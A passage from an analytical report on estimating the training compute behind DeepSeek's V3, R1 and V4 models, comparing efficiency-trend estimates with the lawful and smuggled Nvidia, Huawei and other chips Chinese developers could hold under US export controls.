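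It also did not cover R1, the model that caused the alarm. As Epoch AI pointed out, public discussion of R1 often confused the pretraining, which produced V3, with the reinforcement learning that came afterwards. DeepSeek gave the cost of the reinforcement learning when *Nature* published its paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, in September 2025. The paper reports that the company used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental first version, and for about 80 hours to train R1. Preparing worked examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* correctly describes this as an addition to the roughly $6 million for V3. The $294,000 excludes DeepSeek's earlier tests of the method on a smaller model with A100 chips.

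SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that DeepSeek's entire fleet of servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. DeepSeek shares the fleet with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, and the two use it for financial trading and serving customers as well as for research and training. TechSpot reported the estimate as evidence that the true costs far exceeded DeepSeek's claim, but V3's final run needed only 2,048 of the fleet's chips for about two months.

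| Figure | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | All stages of V3's final training, at an assumed rent | Research, failed attempts, the purchase of chips |
| $294,000 | Reinforcement learning and data preparation for R1 and R1-Zero | V3 itself, earlier tests on a smaller model |
| $1.6 billion plus $944 million | Buying and operating the servers of DeepSeek and High-Flyer, as estimated by outsiders | Nothing relevant, but much of it has no connection with V3 or R1 |

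All three figures could be right, since they measure different things. The cost of developing V3 probably lies between the first and the third. If DeepSeek's final runs took the same share of R&D spending as those of the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, $5.6 million of final training would imply about $25 million to $58 million of R&D compute. This estimate is rough because those shares cover a whole year's work on several models. The cost of a final run is a poor guide to how many chips a company needs to compete, which is what the makers of export controls mainly care about.

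### When tokens or hardware are missing

V3's report is unusually detailed. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documents for 41 open models or groups of models against 24 disclosure requirements. The amount of training data was available for 37 of them, so the 6ND rule can often be used. Only two met the requirement to disclose the final run's compute, but that requirement was strict, and some developers failed it despite publishing their GPU-hours. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 out of 24 for its early models to 5 for V3 and 3 for V4.

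If the token count is missing, an analyst can multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours but no token count for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. At an assumed utilisation of 15 to 35 percent, that is 1.1 to 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The paper also shows that the chip count or training time is often missing. For ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, it lists 2,016 H800s but no token count or training time, so the compute cannot be estimated by either method.

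The other option is to guess the number of tokens, but the guess can be far off. The Chinchilla rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. Applied to total parameters, it gives 13.4 trillion tokens for V3, close to the actual 14.8 trillion, and 32 trillion for the larger version of V4, close to the 33 trillion that DeepSeek reported. For the smaller version, V4 Flash, it gives 5.7 trillion, but DeepSeek used 32 trillion, so the compute estimate would have been nearly six times too low.

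Developers often don't disclose the hardware they used for training. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) studied the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Their software searched each model's page, any linked paper and the code for signs of particular chips, and they used a language model to classify unclear cases. They found no sign of the training hardware for more than 40 percent of the models. The true rate of disclosure is probably lower than this suggests, because the search counted any use of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, as strong evidence of Nvidia chips, and developers also use CUDA to run finished models. Even a correct match often identifies only the manufacturer, while a GPU-hour check requires the type of chip.

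The estimate for DeepSeek's V4 has this problem. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for V4 Pro, so the rule yields 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times V3's pretraining. Attention adds an uncertain amount because DeepSeek trained on sequences of up to a million tokens and didn't say how much of the data it used at each length, but it designed a compressed form of attention that needs much less compute for long texts. Post-training is harder to estimate because DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each area, such as mathematics or coding, partly by reinforcement learning, and then trained one final model to imitate them all.

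The report describes tests of some of V4's software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. It doesn't say which chips trained the model, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) notes, and US officials have said that they were smuggled Blackwells. The same amount of compute fits very different clusters:

| Assumed chip and speed | GPU-hours for V4 Pro's pretraining | Days on 10,000 chips |
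|---|---|---|
| H800 at V3's 35 percent | 7.9 million | 33 |
| B300 at Beam's 21 percent | 5.7 million | 24 |
| B300 at 35 percent | 3.4 million | 14 |

SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had about 10,000 H800s. The company probably bought those chips lawfully and could have pretrained V4 Pro on them in about a month, so the size of that run isn't evidence of smuggling. It doesn't rule smuggling out either, and the experiments behind the run may have needed far more chip time.

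CAISI found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, but OpenAI has not published GPT-5's active parameter count or the number of tokens it was trained on. An analyst comparing the two models can therefore calculate V4 Pro's pretraining compute fairly well but has to guess GPT-5's.

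## Work out how much efficiency explains

DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and took a tenth of the compute by Epoch AI's estimates. Part of that gap is expected, because the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls every year for all developers. An investigator needs to know how fast it falls to work out how much of the gap remains unexplained, but published estimates of that rate differ enormously.

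### How researchers measure the yearly rate

Much of the later work starts from a figure of about threefold a year, which comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with scores for how well each one predicted standard texts. Prediction error falls in a regular way as a model gets more parameters and more training data, so they fitted that pattern and added terms for the passage of time:

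error = A ÷ (N × g^years)^α + B ÷ (D × h^years)^β

N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as in the 6ND rule, and the fit supplies the other constants. The factors g and h make a newer model behave as if it had more parameters and more data than it has. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the product of g and h is the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. In the best fit, the compute needed halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction per year. The 95 percent interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly reductions of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

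The fit assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. In practice some have better methods, and if they also have more compute, the fit can attribute the effect of one to the other. Anson Ho, who co-led the study, accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the true rate could be much lower for this reason.

Another method, which makes fewer assumptions, is to pick a level of capability, note the least compute that any model has used to reach it so far, and measure how fast that minimum falls. Each level has only a few models, so the results vary widely. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated to a full year, that is a 244-million-fold improvement. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* averages the slopes for many levels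 to get the figure in its title, though Epoch AI lists a median of 16-fold for the same author's work.

The sixfold estimate that Ho and colleagues published in 2025 depends heavily on which model family they used to measure the gains from scale. They measured how far capability rises when a developer trains larger models with an unchanged recipe, and credited any further rise to better software. They estimated fivefold progress a year with Meta's first LLaMA models and fourfold with LLaMA 2. With LLaMA 3.1 the estimate was twentyfold, because extra compute had helped that family less, so they credited more of the total rise to software.

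Epoch AI's newest estimate, from February 2026, is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. It is a personal judgement by Ho, who calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Ho also led the 2025 study, so these three estimates are far from independent. Unlike the 2024 figure, the new one includes post-training, and developers publish little about the compute they use for it.

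Efficiency in running a finished model is separate from efficiency in training one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that algorithmic improvements make running a model about three times more efficient each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against treating that figure as confirmation that training efficiency also triples each year.

### Gains that depend on scale and data

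Historical averages don't show where the gains came from. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources by training small models and removing one improvement at a time. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

They then compared the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2023, they estimated total progress since 2012 at 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 study. The switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against data made up 88 percent of the 3,360-fold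 gain on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude, and changing the difference between the two designs' slopes by 25 percent in either direction gives a total as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold.

Neither change gave DeepSeek an advantage over OpenAI, because both companies already used Transformers and the Chinchilla rule had been public since 2022. If anything, gains that grow with scale favour the developer with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues show that an old baseline can be misleading. In their example, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models improves by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold. The normal rate of progress between two modern models seven months apart could therefore be well below the historical average.

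Data is the other large source of efficiency gains. Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model recipes and public data collections from different years between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on each combination. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The newest recipe and data together were only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest, or 1.57-fold a year. This probably underestimates the gains at leading developers, because the runs were too small to benefit from methods that work better at scale and left out synthetic data. Data filtering may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

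### How DeepSeek saved compute, memory and time

Four methods account for most of the engineering that made V3 cheap to train and run.

**Mixture of experts.** For each token, a small router scores the experts and picks the eight with the highest scores, while a shared part of the model processes every token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. By the 6ND rule, training it takes about an eighteenth of the compute needed for a model of the same total size that uses all its parameters. The real gain is much smaller because the model that uses all its parameters would also be more capable. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from earlier studies that mixture of experts needs about half the compute to reach the same performance.

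The method works well only if the experts share the work evenly, because other chips sit idle while an overloaded expert finishes. Developers usually penalise imbalance during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small correction to each expert's score. After each training step, it lowers the correction if the expert received too many tokens and raises it if the expert received too few. The correction affects which experts the router picks, but not how much each expert's output counts.

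**Compressed attention memory.** When a model writes, attention uses two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. Each attention head in each layer has its own pair, so the stored lists soon fill a chip's memory. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses all the heads' keys and values in a layer into one short list, which the model stores with a little information about the token's position and expands when needed. Zhao and colleagues reported that DeepSeek's V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, against 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. MLA mainly saves memory when the model is running. It can also speed up reinforcement learning, where the model has to write many answers, but the V3 report gives no separate figure for the effect on training.

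**8-bit training.** FP8, an 8-bit number format, doubles a chip's theoretical speed compared with 16-bit training, but it has only 256 possible values, so rounding errors are larger. A single unusually large number makes them worse, because the scale has to stretch to fit it and small numbers then round to zero. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek used a separate scale for each group of 128 intermediate values and each 128-by-128 block of weights. The H800 chip also keeps too few digits when it adds up long lists of 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2 percent in one test. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. It also kept attention and a few other sensitive steps at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result. DeepSeek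 didn't publish how much FP8 sped up the full run.

V3's experts are spread across chips in eight servers, so tokens constantly travel between chips. DeepSeek found that this communication took about as long as the calculation itself. Its scheduling method, DualPipe, does both at once. It splits the work into small pieces and pairs a piece going forwards through the network with one going backwards, so the links carry data for one while the chip calculates for the other. If communication and calculation take equal time, overlapping them can at most halve the total. DeepSeek reports that it overlapped nearly all the communication with calculation, but it published no timing of the full run without DualPipe.

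8-bit training and DualPipe get more computation out of each GPU-hour without reducing the number of operations needed. They help explain how 2,048 chips could train V3 in under two months, but not why R1 needed fewer FLOP than o1. Of the four methods, only mixture of experts clearly reduces the FLOP needed, and OpenAI may have used it too.

### What is left of the tenfold gap

Epoch AI puts R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which fits V3's published size and token count. Its figure for o1, 4 × 10²⁵, assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute for post-training. Epoch AI calls this figure a "speculative guesstimate". GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and V3 in December, so normal progress had seven months to narrow the gap:

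residual = ratio of compute ÷ r^(months ÷ 12)

If efficiency improves threefold a year, r^(7/12) is 1.9, and the tenfold gap shrinks to 5.3-fold. If it improves tenfold a year, r^(7/12) is 3.8, and the gap shrinks to 2.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the trend explains 28 percent of the gap in the first case and 58 percent in the second. This is the same correction as the one for a model's lag, so an investigator should apply it only once.

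The table repeats the calculation for other rates and for o1 figures half and twice as large as Epoch AI's guess:

| Yearly progress | Explained by seven months of progress | Left if o1 took 2 × 10²⁵ | Left if o1 took 4 × 10²⁵ | Left if o1 took 8 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 (Patel and Han) | 1.3 | 3.8 | 7.7 | 15.4 |
| 2.1 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.5 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 13.0 |
| 3 (Ho and colleagues, 2024, rounded) | 1.9 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
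| 6 (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 2.8 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| 10 (Epoch AI, 2026) | 3.8 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 50 (top of Epoch AI's range) | 9.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Depending on the two uncertain inputs, DeepSeek did 15 times better than the trend or only half as well. The dates also matter, because only four months separated the preview version of o1 from R1, and even tenfold yearly progress over that time would leave a factor of 4.6 unexplained.

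A residual in this range is weak evidence of hidden chips. V3's number of active parameters is public, so if DeepSeek had secretly used 5.3 times the compute for pretraining, it would have had to train on about 78 trillion tokens instead of 14.8 trillion. That is more than twice what it reported for the much larger V4 Pro over a year later. Undisclosed compute could more easily have gone into experiments or generating training data. Above-average engineering, training on another model's outputs or a wrong guess about o1 could each explain much of the residual.

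### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He guessed that the cost of a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year. The American models he compared with V3 were up to a year old, so he expected a new model of equal strength to cost three to four times less. He also judged V3 to be weaker than those models by about a factor of two, so a total saving of about eightfold would be normal.

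His own figures are roughly consistent. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, and he said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. But the result depends on how much time he allows for efficiency to improve. Over the seven months between GPT-4o and V3, his rate gives a factor of 2.2, and adjusting for the difference in strength raises it to 4.5. Epoch AI's gap is tenfold, so a factor of 2.2 remains unexplained. Allowing a full year would leave a factor of only 1.25. He also thought R1 and o1 gave similar results, so the adjustment for strength may not apply to them.

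Amodei had a stake in the answer, since his company competes with DeepSeek and he was arguing for strict chip controls. But he also knew what a comparable American model had cost, which most commentators didn't, and he credited DeepSeek with innovations in V3, especially in attention memory and mixture of experts.

### Whether scarcity breeds efficiency

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues instead that the controls may have sped up China's progress. On this account, Chinese engineers had to find efficient methods because they couldn't just add more hardware, while developers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them carefully.

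Some of V3's design supports this. DeepSeek limited how many servers each token could visit and wrote its own communication software, and both helped more on the H800 because of its slower links. But part of the benefit was recovering speed that the export rules had taken away, and a developer with H100s would have lost less speed to begin with.

Gregory C. Allen told the House science committee that some of DeepSeek's methods also came from the machine learning and computing work of High-Flyer, its parent hedge fund. He saw some merit in the claim that the export controls had failed to restrain China's AI industry, but rejected the idea that DeepSeek had shown that large numbers of advanced chips were unnecessary. Amodei likewise denied that the controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations. According to press reports, DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips. Amodei guessed that this was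 within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had, so he didn't think DeepSeek was much shorter of resources than they were.

By April 2026, Epoch AI had concluded that developers with a tenth of the compute of richer ones probably innovate more slowly, if anything. They might take more risks, since a failed idea wastes less compute in a small training run. But experiments need compute, some methods help only at scale, and rich companies can hire more of the best researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic paid junior researchers roughly twice as much as DeepSeek did, after adjusting for living costs. The largest innovations, including Transformers and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. Restricted developers can copy published ideas, but so can their rivals, and a new training run takes months.

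In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) added up the compute used for experiments in the original papers behind 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and V3. About half of the innovations needed no more total compute than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. About half could be developed on hardware no faster than eight H100s. Google's researchers, for example, developed the Transformer on one machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations took almost no training compute, though some of these needed many chips at once for a short time. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow the invention of better algorithms in rival countries.

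Barnett's compute totals leave out failed experiments and most later tests of whether a method works at scale. These probably account for much of the compute companies use for research, so an idea can take far more compute to find and verify than its published experiments used. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount per innovation is also growing about 2.5-fold a year. Only 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for V3 came from DeepSeek, and even that share may be too high, because developers tend to cite their own work. Much of V3's efficiency therefore came from methods that any competent reader could find in the research literature.

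Chip scarcity may affect the direction of research more than its speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that past algorithms may have favoured large scale because developers were expanding their compute and looked for methods that would use it. Developers with fewer chips would have reason to look for savings at smaller scale, as Barnett also expects. No one can observe what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited H100s, so the claim that scarcity made it more efficient overall remains unproven.

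### What outsiders can check

Real efficiency gains come from methods that other developers can reproduce. If a company with known hardware adopts a published method and gets a similar gain, the original claim becomes credible. Developers' own figures, such as the 2.5-fold gain that Moonshot claims for Kimi K3, need this kind of test.

Anyone can check part of the account in V3's open weights, including the number and size of its experts, how many it uses per token and how far its attention compresses the stored lists. A training schedule such as DualPipe can't be seen in the weights, so outsiders have to test it on their own chips.

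The training data is the hardest part to check, because DeepSeek describes V3's data only in general terms and hasn't released it. Better data produced most of the savings in Patel and Han's experiments, and Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes a similar case for the whole industry, though it also names MLA as one of the larger recent changes in architecture. If an outside team copied V3's architecture and training method but got a weaker model from the same compute, it couldn't tell whether DeepSeek had filtered public text better, generated good data with its own models or included the outputs of a rival's model.

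## Count the chips the developer could hold lawfully

After estimating the compute a model needed, an investigator has to compare it with the chips the developer had. Counting the lawful chips first makes sense because outsiders have better records of them. The investigator lists the chips the developer could legally buy in each period, looks for evidence that it bought them, and subtracts those that were broken or used for other work. The investigator then compares the remaining chip time with what the model needed. If that time was enough, the model's strength alone is no reason to suspect hidden chips.

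### What each lawful chip could do

The H800, the strongest training chip that Chinese companies could lawfully buy before 2026, calculates as fast as the H100. Nvidia slowed its links to other chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, but DeepSeek avoided much of the resulting delay when it trained V3.

The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's calculating speed, but it has more memory and can read from it faster. This suits it to running finished models, because a chip has to read the model's weights from memory for every new token, and the reading often takes longer than the arithmetic. In training, the arithmetic matters more. V3's pretraining took 54 days on 2,048 H800s. At the same utilisation, it would have taken about a year on the same number of H20s. The H200 matches the H100's calculating speed and has more memory, which is also faster. Business Standard's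 *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) calls it roughly six times as powerful as the H20.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how many of these chips Chinese buyers obtained, mostly from Epoch AI's sales data:

| Chip | Period of lawful sale counted | Speed (H100 = 1) | Chips bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 0.32 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
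| A800 | October 2022 to autumn 2023 | 0.32 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | Late 2022 to autumn 2023 | 1 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 0.15 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | Roughly as for the H20 | 0.66 | 32,500 | 21,500 |

Chinese companies bought about thirteen times as many H20s as H800s, but the H20s' combined calculating speed was less than twice that of the H800s. Counting the two chips together is therefore a poor way to estimate how much training the companies could do.

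### DeepSeek's holdings

The best-documented part of DeepSeek's chip stock is a cluster called Fire-Flyer 2. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes 10,000 A100s in about 1,250 servers, built in 2021, before the first chip rule. High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent hedge fund, must have bought the chips, because it didn't spin off DeepSeek until 2023. But the paper appeared under DeepSeek's name, and it thanks staff of both companies and confirms that the cluster trains DeepSeek's language models.

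In theory, 10,000 A100s are about as fast as 3,200 H100s, which is more than the 2,048 H800s that trained V3. But the cluster was poorly suited to a model like V3 because eight chips shared one network card. For large mixture-of-experts models, An and colleagues propose a design that gives every chip its own card. When they trained a small model of this type, efficiency fell from 93 percent on 320 chips to 76 percent on 640.

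The evidence for DeepSeek's Hopper chips is weaker. DeepSeek has disclosed the 2,048 H800s it used for V3, but the larger numbers are outside estimates. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had around 50,000 Hoppers, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. heise online's *DeepSeek* lists the other 30,000 as H20s and describes the H100s as coming from the grey market. Those H100s would be contraband unless DeepSeek or High-Flyer installed them abroad before November 2023.

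Heise online suggests that Alexandr Wang may have confused H100s with Hopper chips in general, which include the H800 and H20, when he claimed that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. The 50,000 mixed Hopper chips have the calculating speed of only about 24,500 H100s, and four fifths of them are types that DeepSeek could have bought lawfully.

| Version of DeepSeek's stock | H100-equivalents | Share of a year's capacity needed to train V3 |
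|---|---|---|
| 10,000 A100s only | 3,200 | 10% |
| SemiAnalysis's estimate, lawful types only | 17,600 | 1.8% |
| SemiAnalysis's estimate, including 10,000 H100s | 27,600 | 1.2% |
| Wang's 50,000 H100s | 50,000 | 0.6% |

V3's final run can't show whether DeepSeek had a hidden stock of chips, because it is consistent with every account of the company's holdings that includes Hopper chips. A company with 10,000 H800s could have set aside 2,048 of them for 54 days, and so could one with 50,000 banned H100s.

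### Subtract the chips that were not free

The total work a developer did over a year or more is a better test than one run. The chip time available for it is:

available GPU-hours = chips × share in working order × share free for research and training × hours in the period

Suppose DeepSeek had 10,000 H800s, 90 percent of them worked, and half of the working chips were free. Both fractions are invented for illustration. The free chips would provide 39 million GPU-hours a year, and V3's final training took 2.8 million. If final runs made up 10 to 23 percent of DeepSeek's R&D compute, as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, the whole effort behind V3 took 12 to 29 million GPU-hours, which is still less than the free chips would provide in a year.

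The lawful stock doesn't have the wide margin for V4 that it had for V3. Pretraining V4 Pro would have taken about 7.9 million GPU-hours on H800s, and the same shares imply 35 to 82 million for the whole effort. The free H800s would have supplied about 53 million in the sixteen months between the two models. DeepSeek could have moved some of the work to its A100s and H20s, so even the upper end of the range wouldn't prove that it had hidden chips.

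Outsiders can only guess the two shares, especially because DeepSeek and High-Flyer use the same chips. The division is even harder to estimate because Fire-Flyer 2's software can interrupt a job, save its progress and resume it later, so the same chip may do several kinds of work in a week.

Breakdowns are also hard to count. Faults in the links between paired chips caused 43 percent of the chip errors that An and colleagues recorded over a year, and a reset fixes most memory errors. An error log therefore records many more faults than there are lost chips. ChinaTalk doesn't subtract burnt-out chips from its national count, so that count is somewhat too high.

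### The national total

ChinaTalk's central estimate for China in 2026 is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million:

| Source of compute | Central estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
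| Chips used remotely abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

Only the first two rows list lawful holdings inside China, and together they make up slightly less than half of the total. Their ranges are the narrowest because company accounts cover these holdings.

A second article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, also arrives at 2.8 million, but starts from the work that China's chips do. It estimates that answering users' requests and similar work would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents running non-stop. Chips doing such work are busy only about 55 percent of the time, so 431,000 are needed, and training adds 128,000. The article then assumes that only a fifth of China's stock is in use at any moment, so it multiplies the total by five.

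The agreement between the two articles is weak support for either, because the second method would give 5.6 million if a tenth of the stock were in use and 1.9 million if three tenths were. The final multiplication may also count some idle time twice, since the earlier steps already allow for idle chips.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk's figures for the same manufacturers imply nearly 6 percent, but the two estimates share much of their data. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where chips had gone, regardless of who bought them. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10 percent of the AI compute since 2022 ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself. Customs records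 may capture some chips that sales accounts miss, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean more lawful purchases.

None of these totals shows what one developer could use. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus Explained* describes companies and local governments that bought chips during the AI boom, hoping for easy profits, and put them in scattered, low-quality data centres. Those chips belong in the national count, but a developer could hardly train a large model on them.

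### Licensed chips that did not arrive

A licence to sell chips doesn't mean anyone received them. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Nvidia promised Chinese customers about 700,000 of the chips. Beijing then told companies to stop buying, and the chips sat unused, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. An investigator who counted them in China's stock would have overstated the stock by about 105,000 H100-equivalents.

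The H200 is harder to count because some did arrive. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Some of this may not be H200 revenue, since Nvidia gave no breakdown, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. The sum is also too small to cover the roughly 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong. That would mean a price of $4,000 per chip, while CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports an asking price of about $900,000 for a server with eight H200s on the mainland's unofficial market. Nvidia may not have booked the sale of most of the Hong Kong chips yet.

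The best figure for a single developer's lawful holdings is the 10,000 or so H200s that several large internet companies each received. That many H200s can calculate as fast as all the H800s in SemiAnalysis's estimate for DeepSeek. The deliveries came in the few months before November 2026, too late to explain the strength of V4, which DeepSeek released in April.

### Huawei's chips

Chinese developers can also buy domestic chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend series. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents Epoch expects from Nvidia. Taking the high end of Epoch's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia raises the share to only 6 percent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimates about 4 percent, despite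 assuming Huawei will make 2 million chips.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's chip output. Half of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate use a slower type of memory, and another 430,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, runs 8-bit calculations at about half the H100's speed. The real gap is probably wider because Huawei's less mature software leaves more of the theoretical speed unused.

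Chinese-made chips belong in a developer's count. The delivery company Meituan said in June 2026 that it had trained a model on 50,000 of them. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push* reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to run its models. On paper, these would have nearly three times the total computing speed of all the chips that SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 DeepSeek had. DeepSeek doesn't currently plan to train on them, but using them to serve users could free its Nvidia chips for training. Huawei may need more than a year to deliver the order.

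### How purchase evidence misleads

Supplier revenue by country is the main evidence for the national figures. Epoch AI notes that China accounted for 19 percent of Nvidia's data centre sales while the H800 was on the market. Dividing revenue by price gives a number of chips, and this works best for chips such as the H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed for China. Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide, so China's share of those sales is much less certain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds that suppliers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. That company may be in a different country from the final buyer, and the chips may not be in use until months later.

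Share prospectuses can show how much a developer spends on compute, as they did for MiniMax and Z.ai, but a total in dollars doesn't identify the chips. Job advertisements are even less reliable. SemiAnalysis mentions DeepSeek advertisements that offered access to tens of thousands of chips without usage limits. Recruiters have reason to make that number sound large, and the company may not own the chips.

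Companies in the same group can also share a cluster, which can make a chip count too high or too low. Counting every chip High-Flyer owns overstates what DeepSeek could use for AI, while counting only the chips DeepSeek bought itself leaves out the 10,000 A100s. Moonshot's reported use of an Alibaba cluster raises the same problem between separate companies.

A developer can also use its lawful chips to hide later unlawful purchases. If it is known to own H800s, it can say that it trained a model on them when it used H100s, and a GPU-hour check would not reveal the difference. H200s can be hidden in a similar way, since CNA's sources say that some entered China with approval while small numbers arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes. A company with papers for 10,000 H200s could run 12,000, and no one could tell from its models. This concealment fails only when the developer's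 total work clearly exceeds what its documented chips could have done, or when someone finds a chip that it could never have bought lawfully, such as a Blackwell.

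## Look for hidden hardware

A Blackwell chip inside China is strong evidence of smuggling, but it doesn't show what anyone used the chip for. An investigator needs one kind of evidence to find out how many banned chips reach China and another to find out whether a developer trained a particular model on them.

### How many banned chips reach China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be roughly a third of China's total compute. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total at each of those points and combined the two estimates.

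Epoch AI tallied the chips reported as diverted or missing in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The total was about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Two allegations account for nine tenths of that computing power. One concerns $2.5 billion of servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro, and the other concerns about 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

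Epoch AI then lowered the total to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The last adjustment matters most. Epoch AI's central guess is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly because research on tax evasion and corporate fraud finds similar rates. But it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible, and the total is eight times larger at 10 percent than at 80 percent. Its central estimate for the supply end is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

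The other estimate starts in China, where selling export-controlled chips is legal and reporters can find dealers fairly easily:

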